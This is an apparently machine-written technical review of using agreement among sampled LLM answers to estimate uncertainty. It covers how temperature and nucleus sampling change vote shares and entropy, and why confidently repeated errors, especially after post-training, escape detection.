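For short answers, the 90 calls needed to judge every pair of 10 samples raise the total compute from 10 times that of a single answer to about 80 times. For long reasoning, the same calls raise it only from 10 times to 11.4, so taking fewer samples saves much more compute than using a more efficient judge. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that their method, with about five samples, takes roughly ten times the compute of a single answer.

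A small entailment model greatly reduces the computation needed to judge whether answers agree, but it can still be slow. McCabe and Huang estimate that generating the answers for their experiments took 30 to 35 hours of GPU time, while clustering them took about three days on a CPU. Calculating the entropies takes little time. Ciosek and colleagues needed more than a week on one GPU to generate their answers and about 12 minutes on a CPU to estimate the entropies.

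Adaptive sampling lowers the average number of samples but can make each user wait longer, because the stopping rule needs some answers before it can request more, whereas a system can request a fixed set of ten all at once. Requesting samples in small batches is a compromise. *Strategic Self-Consistency* shows that if an outside provider runs the stopping rule and charges for each sample, a dishonest one can inflate the number of samples and make each extra one appear necessary. An operator can avoid this by running the stopping rule and requesting the samples itself.

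## Temperature and other sampling settings

An operator who can't draw more samples can still change how much the answers vary. Temperature has the largest effect, and it changes both the vote share and the entropy for the same model and question.

### The temperature formula

If a token has probability p_i at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Temperature 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them all to add up to 1, which favours the likeliest token. Temperature 2 takes square roots, which brings the probabilities closer together. At temperature 0 the exponent would be infinite, so the software simply takes the likeliest token.

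Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3:

| Temperature | Top answer | Other answer | Chance that five samples all give the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

A system that required five identical samples would show the top answer about five times as often at temperature 0.5 as at temperature 2.

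Temperature also affects wording. In the Olympic example, the probability of "Melbourne" as the first token is 0.91 at temperature 0.5, 0.70 at temperature 1 and 0.52 at temperature 2. The probability of the exact string "Melbourne", with no comma or country after it, falls faster, from 0.77 to 0.49 to 0.32. A system that uses exact matching is therefore more sensitive to temperature than one that groups answers by meaning.

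### Two questions that change places

Temperature can also reverse which of two questions looks safer. For example, question A might have two single-token answers with a probability of 0.5 each, while question B has one at 0.5 and ten others at 0.05 each.

| Temperature | A: top share | B: top share | A: entropy | B: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
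| 2 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

Agreement on question A is the same at every temperature, because two equal probabilities stay equal. Question B looks much safer to answer than A at temperature 0.5 and much less safe at temperature 2. If the model is calibrated at temperature 1, the top answer to B is right half the time, but a system that sampled at temperature 0.5 and required a share of 0.8 would usually show that answer anyway.

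An operator who changes the temperature therefore has to choose the threshold again, and can't assume that the questions will stay in the same order when ranked by agreement.

### When the leading answer changes

Temperature rescales the probabilities of individual tokens, not of meanings, so lowering it can change which answer is most common among the samples. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Melbourne" with probability 0.3, with "In" with probability 0.3 and with "Sydney" with probability 0.4, and that "In" always leads to "In Melbourne". At temperature 1, 60% of samples mean Melbourne. This falls to 53% at 0.5 and to 43% at 0.3, where Sydney becomes the more common answer. Greedy decoding also gives "Sydney", because it is the most likely first token.

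In a long chain of reasoning, temperature affects thousands of tokens, so nobody can work out its effect on the final answer from the formula alone. Li and colleagues measured this effect for majority voting on mathematics problems. As they raised the temperature, single samples became less accurate, but the majority answer from a very large number of samples became more accurate, and the best temperature was often near 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower, because higher temperatures scatter the votes and more samples are then needed to identify the most common answer. These results show how often the majority answer is right, not how well its share of the votes separates right answers from wrong ones.

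### Why temperature 1 is special

At temperature 1, the software samples from the probabilities the model computed. The training loss applies to those same probabilities, so the argument that base models should be calibrated applies only to samples at temperature 1. If a calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 0.7, that answer is right 70% of the time, but at temperature 0.5 it will make up 84% of the samples on average. A calibrated model therefore looks overconfident at temperatures below 1 and underconfident at temperatures above 1.

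At temperature 1, any gap between an answer's share of the samples and its accuracy comes from the model rather than the sampling, so a post-trained model can still be miscalibrated. Li and colleagues suggest that training at temperature 1 may explain why voting often works best near that value, though they did not test this.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) sampled programs at temperature 1 to get varied outputs. It also noted that temperature 1 is usually the default for requests to commercial models, which helps explain the setting's popularity.

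### Which temperature ranks answers best

An operator who needs only a ranking can choose the temperature that separates questions best. Suppose two questions each have two possible answers, and the top answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The table gives the chance that five samples per question rank them correctly, counting a tie as half:

| Temperature | Correct ranking | Both questions unanimous for the top answer |
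|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 40% |
| 1 | 78% | 10% |
| 2 | 68% | 2% |

At a low temperature, both questions usually produce five identical answers, so their agreement scores tie. At a high temperature, the two probabilities move closer together and random variation hides the difference, so the best setting is somewhere in between.

Kuhn and colleagues found that the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA peaked at temperature 0.5. Higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers. The experiments used OPT, a family of base models from 2022, so 0.5 isn't necessarily a good setting for a current model. Lin, Trivedi and Sun used each model's default temperature, which was 0.6 for Llama 2 and 1 for the others, then repeated their tests at 0.5. They did not expect scores based on sampling to work at all at a very low temperature.

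Other studies favour a slightly higher range. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the probability of a label by running a reasoning model repeatedly, and the best temperature was between 0.7 and 1. At temperatures up to 1, extra samples always helped, though by less and less.

The effect of temperature may also be smaller than the noise in a small test. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) used a signal based on whether the entropy of sampled answers falls steadily as a model reasons. On 300 problems, reasoning chains with a steady fall were more accurate than the rest by 23.1 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1. According to the paper, low temperatures hide uncertainty and high ones add irrelevant noise, but the four gaps show no clear peak. Each has a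 standard error of about 6 points, so chance could account for much of the variation.

Published studies therefore chose temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 through a mix of one early result, compromise and default settings, and none of these temperatures is best for every model.

### Agreement that temperature doesn't break

Lowering the temperature makes wrong answers more consistent. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked at wrong answers to questions that a model had answered correctly under another prompt. With Mistral models, more of these wrong answers had low semantic entropy at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1, as the formula predicts. This doesn't by itself make 0.5 worse for ranking, because right answers also become more consistent.

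Raising the temperature has a limited effect on answers the model strongly prefers. If an answer has a probability of 0.99 and its only rival has 0.01, five samples at temperature 1.5 will all give the first answer about 80% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, this happens 11% of the time.

Liu varied the temperature for Qwen3-14B on 50 TruthfulQA questions, with five samples each. All five samples formed a single meaning cluster on 62% of the questions at temperature 0.3 and on 38% at 1.5. Well over half of the unanimous questions therefore stayed unanimous after a fivefold increase in temperature, so an operator can't rely on a high temperature to expose an error that the model is likely to repeat.

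### Using several temperatures at once

The best temperature differs between models and between kinds of question. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) found that semantic entropy for Falcon-40B worked best at 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems. For the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, it worked best at 1 on TriviaQA. Finding these values takes graded questions and many samples, and the operator has to repeat the search for every new model and task.

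Their alternative is to draw each sample at a different temperature. With five samples, they used 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1. They then computed the uncertainty score as if all five samples came from the same temperature.

They tested four models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, BioASQ and SVAMP, with 1,000 questions from each set except SVAMP, which is smaller. They compared the mixture with three ways of choosing a single temperature:

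- the temperature with the best result on the test questions themselves, which no operator could know in advance;
- the temperature that did best on average for other models and other question sets;
- a random choice from the same five temperatures.

For discrete semantic entropy, the AUROCs average out as follows over the 16 combinations of model and question set:

| Choice of temperature | Mean AUROC |
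|---|---|
| Best on the test questions | 0.756 |
| Five different temperatures | 0.738 |
| Best on average elsewhere | 0.722 |
| Random | 0.711 |

The mixture beat the temperature chosen from other tasks in 12 of the 16 combinations. Its largest advantage was for Falcon-40B on SVAMP, 0.750 against 0.626. It did worse for Mistral-7B on BioASQ, 0.683 against 0.723.

Averaged over the five uncertainty scores tested, the mixture performed 3.77% worse than the best fixed temperature, compared with 5.34% worse for the temperature chosen from other tasks and 5.85% worse for a random one. Cecere and colleagues describe the mixture as statistically equal to the best fixed temperature because the differences were within the margin of error. The best fixed temperature still did better on average, although choosing it on the test questions inflates its results.

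The mixture mainly protects against choosing a bad temperature. An operator with a few hundred graded questions could do as well or better by tuning one temperature. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, reached a similar conclusion for a different goal, getting at least one correct answer among K attempts. They drew about 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, then calculated the best possible mixture. This mixture beat any single fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K, but most of that advantage disappeared once they tuned the single temperature to K. An even spread of temperatures did somewhat worse than a well-tuned single one.

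A vote share from mixed temperatures also has no simple meaning as a probability, because it depends on how the samples are spread across temperatures. For the Olympic question, Melbourne's share would average 0.87 under the five-temperature scheme, compared with 0.70 at temperature 1. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) describes two other schedules, which would give different values. One concentrates the samples near the middle temperature, and the other favours low temperatures.

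Adjusting the temperature in response to the answers is riskier for abstention. Li and colleagues draw five samples, then lower the temperature by 0.1 if the gap between the two leading answers is small and raise it by 0.1 if the gap is large. They adjust it once more after drawing half of the samples. This helps voting, mostly when the starting temperature is poor. For the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with 40 samples, average accuracy over ten starting temperatures rose from 36.5% to 38.7%, while the best accuracy rose only from 40.8% to 41.0%. But the rule raises agreement on questions where the model is unsure and lowers it where the model is confident. This would shrink the difference in vote share between those questions, so a system that uses vote share to decide when to abstain should measure agreement at a fixed temperature.

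### Nucleus sampling

Nucleus sampling removes unlikely tokens before the draw. It keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their combined probability to reach a limit, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Most services call the limit top_p. A related setting, top_k, keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens instead.

With top_p at 0.8, the first token of the Olympic answer can only be "Melbourne" or "Sydney", which together have a probability of 0.9. This excludes "Stockholm" and raises Melbourne's share from 0.70 to 0.78. With top_p at 0.6, "Melbourne" alone reaches the limit, so every sample names Melbourne and measured agreement is perfect.

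This cutoff can hide differences in probability that matter for abstention. With top_p at 0.9, any one-token answer with a probability of at least 0.9 appears in every sample. Answers with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.999 therefore both get a vote share of 1, however many samples are drawn. An operator who wants the model to answer only the safest questions can't use vote share to distinguish between these two cases.

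The effects of temperature and top_p also add up. Lin, Trivedi and Sun ran Llama 2 with its defaults, a temperature of 0.6 and top_p of 0.9. If the software applies temperature first, these settings raise Melbourne's share in the Olympic example from 0.70 to 0.89. Two models with identical probabilities could therefore appear to differ in confidence only because their default settings differ.

Liu compared several settings for Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions, with ten samples each:

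| Setting | All samples in one cluster | Average clusters | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 28.5% | 3.58 | 0.832 |
| Temperature 1, top_p 0.95 | 30.0% | 3.55 | 0.827 |
| Temperature 1, top_p 0.9 | 33.5% | 3.40 | 0.786 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 30.0% | 2.96 | 0.668 |

Nucleus sampling had a small effect here, and the 95% interval for the 33.5% figure, 27% to 40%, includes the result without it. Temperature 0.7 reduced the number of clusters more but hardly changed the share of unanimous questions. Liu points out that no alternative setting made unanimity less common, but this is to be expected because all three alternatives make sampling less random.

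To measure agreement, an operator who controls these settings should turn nucleus sampling off by setting top_p to 1. At a high temperature, though, very unlikely tokens can turn an answer into nonsense, so limiting them may help.

### One temperature to show, another to test

Many studies draw the answer shown to the user separately from the samples used to test it, because the answer should be as accurate as possible while the samples must be able to vary. Simhi and colleagues draw ten test samples at temperature 1 and one more answer at 0.1, as Farquhar and colleagues did. Cecere and colleagues also grade a separate answer drawn at 0.1.

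This arrangement can catch errors in the greedy answer. Orly and colleagues found a common type of question that a model gets wrong with greedy decoding but is likely to get right at temperatures slightly above 0. On such a question, most of the test samples would contradict the answer shown.

The system detects the contradiction only if it uses the share of test samples that match the shown answer. In the earlier example, where the greedy answer is "Sydney" and 60% of samples mean Melbourne, that share is 0.4, while the share for the most common answer is 0.6.

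### Services that fix the settings

Many current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models when they reason, don't let the operator set the temperature. Anthropic also tells developers to omit top_p and top_k for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Some models accept a temperature setting but allow only one value. Users report in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the small GPT-5 models accepted only a temperature of 1.

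Software that passes requests on to several providers can hide these limits. According to LiteLLM, a request to Claude Fable 5.1 with a non-default temperature or top_p returns an error, so the developer notices. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores such settings. A developer could then request five samples at five temperatures and receive five samples at the default temperature without knowing it.

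To test whether a service applies the temperature setting, an operator can pick a question on which the model's answers vary, then send it 20 times at the default temperature and 20 times at 0.1. If the answers vary just as much at 0.1, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

If a service fixes the temperature, an operator can't reproduce results that depend on a temperature of 0.5 or a mixture of temperatures, or generate a low-temperature answer to display. Samples still vary because the service picks tokens at random. The operator can often still choose how much the model reasons. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has five effort levels, with "high" as the default. Changing the level can change both the answers and how often they agree, so an operator who chose a threshold at one level needs to recheck it on graded questions before using it at another.

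## When the samples agree on a wrong answer

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, more samples only add to the agreement, and a higher temperature may not produce a different answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They take the model's greedy answer, draw 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and use an entailment model to compare all 16 answers. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as it does, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

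Requiring 15 matches is strict, because an answer with a probability of 0.95 at this temperature would produce 15 matches only 46% of the time. But the low temperature also makes matches more likely. If that answer and its only rival were single tokens, its probability at temperature 1 would be about 0.81. Some self-consistent errors would therefore vary if the system sampled at temperature 1.

### Errors that remain as models grow

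Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in post-trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which agreement can't detect, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

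They then tested several scores on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used two test sets with the same number of errors and the same number of right answers. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two sources of questions.

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
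|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. Discrete semantic entropy is 0 when all samples agree, so a right answer can at best tie with a self-consistent error. If 90% of right answers also had an entropy of 0, AUROC would be 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, close to most of the measured values. Two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5, so some self-consistent errors evidently had an entropy above 0.

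The overall AUROC depends on the mixture of errors. If w is the share of errors that are self-consistent, and both kinds face the same right answers, then

overall AUROC = w × (AUROC on self-consistent errors) + (1 − w) × (AUROC on inconsistent errors)

For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC was 0.46 for self-consistent errors and 0.88 for other errors. The overall AUROC would be 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent, 0.67 if half were and 0.57 if three quarters were. A model can therefore become more accurate while agreement becomes a worse guide to its remaining errors, if a larger share of them are self-consistent.

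Self-consistent errors also limit how far abstention can lower the error rate on the questions a model answers. Suppose a model's samples all agree on 65 out of 100 questions, and it gets 5 of those wrong. The samples differ on the other 35, and it gets 15 of those wrong. Answering only when all the samples agree lowers the error rate from 20% to 7.7%. A stricter agreement threshold can't lower it further, because the samples already agree completely on the remaining questions.

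### High agreement on hard questions

Ding measured how often high agreement coincides with wrong answers on difficult questions. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants drew 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1, 50 per question, at temperature 1. The questions came from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options.

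The rank correlation between the top share and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. It was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, so agreement did carry some information. These are some of the results on GPQA Diamond, where an entry is one participant's 50 samples for one question:

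| Model | Most common answer right | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those entries | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

The largest model's samples agreed most often, but the model was no more accurate than the mini version. Always showing its most common answer would have given a wrong answer 52% of the time. Requiring 80% agreement would have withheld 23% of the answers and lowered the error rate only to 48%. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same rule would have withheld 41% of the answers and lowered the error rate from 42% to 28%.

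The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and known versions, drawing 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more than the mini version's, with an average top share of 0.89 against 0.82, and both models were right on 48% of the questions.

Many of these errors also persisted when the prompt changed. For 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who asked GPT-4.1 the question got answers with at least 80% agreement and at most 30% accuracy. Some of these cases may come from faults in the benchmark, since Ding found a few questions that seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

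Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. For each of 48 questions, Ding drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 with each of two random orders. The most common answer had the same content under all three orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, compared with an average of 25% expected if position had no effect. Shuffling also lowered accuracy, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, but the uncertainty intervals overlap.

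Small models can do even worse on the same benchmark. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Majority voting was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

Majority voting lowers accuracy on a question when the model's most probable answer is wrong. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.5, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time. Voting still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on some questions outweighed losses on a larger number.

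High agreement also did little to identify right answers, which matters more for abstention. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, compared with 25% for random guessing. Llama did better when its agreement was low, although its high-agreement group had only 21 of the 151 questions in the main test. Bahuguna could not explain why agreement failed.

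### Newer models and models that reason

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and isn't a reasoning model, so these results may not apply to current systems. Ding ran a smaller check on three later models, sampling ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. Its rank correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.44 for Opus and 0.29 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

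Ding takes this as a sign that the most consistent model in a family may be the least trustworthy when its sampled answers agree. The evidence for this is thin, since Opus was right on only about two fewer questions than Sonnet, and Haiku had the weakest correlation of the three. Sonnet's result also shows that agreement can rank answers well even on these questions.

A more controlled test of reasoning comes from Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, so Althoubi could switch reasoning on and off while keeping the same model. Two sizes answered each question eight times at temperature 0.6. The study measures how likely two wrong samples for the same question are to match:

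C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), over every wrong answer a

Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that give answer a. In the Olympic example, the wrong samples are "Sydney", "Sydney" and "Stockholm". One of the three pairs matches, so C is 1/3. The next table gives the averages without reasoning, then with it. MATH-500 and AMC contain competition mathematics, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions with up to ten options on many subjects.

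| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also changes which questions the model gets wrong, and those it still gets wrong might have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where the model produced at least two wrong samples both with and without reasoning. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

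Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. A system that uses reasoning therefore makes far fewer errors, but checking agreement is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

### A stable preference for one wrong answer

Samples may agree on a wrong answer because the model consistently favours it for that question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimate how much of the agreement such a preference explains. They work with batches of samples, such as the 50 that one of Ding's participants drew for one question:

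1. Take a batch whose most common answer is wrong and record its top share.
2. Use the other batches for the same question to estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each wrong one.
3. Simulate many new batches by drawing answers independently with those probabilities.
4. Keep the simulated batches whose most common answer is wrong and average their top shares.
5. Divide this average by the average top share of the real batches from step 1.

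If the result is close to 100%, a fixed preference for each question can explain the agreement. In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, the result was 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Zhang and colleagues then collected new samples from five open models in the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families, using one prompt throughout, and got 100% to 106% for every model on both question sets. They attribute the excess over 100% to estimating each preference from only a few batches.

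For the open models, a fixed preference should explain the agreement almost by definition, because repeated samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws from the same distribution. The GPT-4.1 batches came from people who used different prompts, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them. Suppose half of the prompts always led to one wrong answer and half always led to another. Every real batch would have a top share of 1, but simulated batches of 50 would split almost evenly and have an average top share of about 0.56. The method would explain only 56% of the agreement, even though the model has a stable preference under each prompt.

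Zhang and colleagues found that letting the preference vary between batches more than accounts for the unexplained agreement on AIME. They acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the sampling procedure. When samples agree on a wrong answer, another batch from the same prompt therefore usually wouldn't correct it, but a different prompt may lead to a different answer. The method doesn't explain where the preference comes from.

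### The effect of post-training

Post-training is one possible source of this agreement. Liu compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions, drawing ten samples per question at temperature 1 and grouping them by character overlap. All ten samples fell into one cluster on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained one.

The effect was much smaller in other model families. Liu also followed two series of models through successive stages of training. In both, the developers fine-tuned a base model on example answers, then applied direct preference optimization. The developers of the Tulu 3 series added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

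| Model | Questions with one cluster | Average clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Zephyr series: base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr series: example answers | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr series: preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 series: base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
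| Tulu 3 series: example answers | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3 series: preference training and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that preference training is the main cause. In the Zephyr series, however, both stages reduced the average number of clusters by about 0.6, and the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a change from three questions to eight. The last stage of Tulu 3 training hardly reduced variety. The results fit better with an effect that depends on the training recipe, so an operator has to measure it for each model.

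The judge may also exaggerate the difference. Ten samples from the Qwen base model formed more than nine clusters on average, probably in part because character overlap separates answers that differ only in wording. In Liu's test with longer answers, the post-trained model's samples formed a single cluster on 8% of questions, down from 32%. These figures also count agreement on right answers, so they don't show how many errors became self-consistent.

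In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions. They called an answer near-certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 near-certain errors each, and the post-trained versions made 560 to 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase.

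This increase occurs partly because post-trained models are near-certain more often, including when they are right. The counts imply that the error rate among near-certain answers rose from about 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the post-trained ones. This increase is smaller than 10 to 35 times, but it is the relevant one for a system that shows every near-certain answer.

Huang and colleagues then drew ten samples for each near-certain error at temperature 0.7. The post-trained models repeated the same wrong answer in all ten samples for 68.4% of these errors. Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones. That can't be a general effect of post-training, since semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 0.79 on the six chat models in its original test. The 0.51 may be so low because Huang and colleagues' test concentrated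 on near-certain answers.

The chat format alone doesn't explain the increase. When Huang and colleagues gave the base and post-trained versions of three models the same plain prompts, the post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors. The exact multiples are uncertain because the paper gives 1,768 near-certain errors for the post-trained Qwen3-8B in one place and 924 in another. The increase itself is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' earlier finding that post-trained models are usually overconfident when they answer directly.

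### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Some of these errors occur even though the model can produce the right answer. Simhi and colleagues tested this with base and post-trained versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models. They counted a model as knowing an answer if its greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5 all matched the reference. They then asked the same question with other prompts, including ordinary instructions to be accurate. For example, Llama 3.1 8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the arctic fox when instructed to be truthful.

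In the main tests, the new prompts led to wrong answers on about 4% to 14% of the questions that a model knew. Between 9% and 43% of those wrong answers had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the certainty measure (token probabilities or semantic entropy). Base models made such errors too, so post-training can't be the only cause, though it may make models more confident in their wrong answers. About a fifth of the Mistral base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

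Changing the prompt can expose many of these errors. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors that a model made on Natural Questions under two different prompts, using semantic entropy to measure confidence. Errors common to both prompts made up 13% to 27% of all the confident errors made under either. Random sets of wrong answers overlapped by only 4% to 10%, so confident errors recurred more than chance would predict. But even at 27% overlap, only about 42% of the confident errors under one prompt would recur under the other, if both prompts produced equally many.

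### Whether another model makes the same error

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Simhi and colleagues also found little overlap between models. On questions that both models in a pair knew, only 9% to 16% of the errors made by at least one model were common to both.

Ding found much more overlap between GPT-4.1 and the Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The expected rate in the table is how often two models would choose the same wrong option by chance, given how often each model chose each option when it was wrong.

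| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 31% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 38% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 27% | 50% |

The difference for Opus could be due to chance. All four models were marked wrong on six of the questions, including one where every model answered D and the answer key listed B. Some of these shared errors may therefore come from faulty keys.

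Ding's observed rates leave out questions that the second model answered correctly, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the 9.6%. GPT-4.1 was wrong on roughly 24 of the 46 questions, so Haiku and Sonnet each repeated about four in ten of its errors, and Opus repeated a quarter. These shares are still well above 9.6%, but the questions were harder, and with only three wrong options, two models can easily pick the same one. A second model would have exposed most of the errors in both tests, but agreement between models is weaker evidence on hard multiple-choice questions. A second model will also contradict some right answers, so this check lowers coverage.

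A second model can also help without answering the question itself. Tan and colleagues had another model read the question and the first model's answer, then trained a classifier on the second model's hidden states. On self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a classifier that used only Llama 3.1 70B's states had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for one that used Qwen's own states. When the second model was either of two 3-billion-parameter models, the AUROC was about 0.81. An operator with black-box access to the answering model could use this method with an open second model, but would need graded answers to train the classifier.

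### Confidence that follows consistency

Asking the model how confident it is might also reveal errors that sampling misses, but the evidence is mixed. On 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, Ding found that agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence. Both estimates have wide intervals, and the software could read a confidence rating for only 39 of the 50 questions.

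*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on 100 TriviaQA questions with two models from different families. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra samples. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all its samples agreed on the wrong answer. Those four errors could at best tie with the right answers on agreement, so agreement's AUROC for that model could not have exceeded 0.78. The other model made eight errors, two of them with unanimous agreement. With only 17 errors in total, the size of stated confidence's advantage is very uncertain.

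Training a model to estimate its own accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. On topics left out of the training data, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73 after training, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the untrained models stated in words.

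They also measured each model's consistency, which is 1 when it gives one option all the probability and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained confidence score correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The score was much too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even when the model's accuracy was close to 0.

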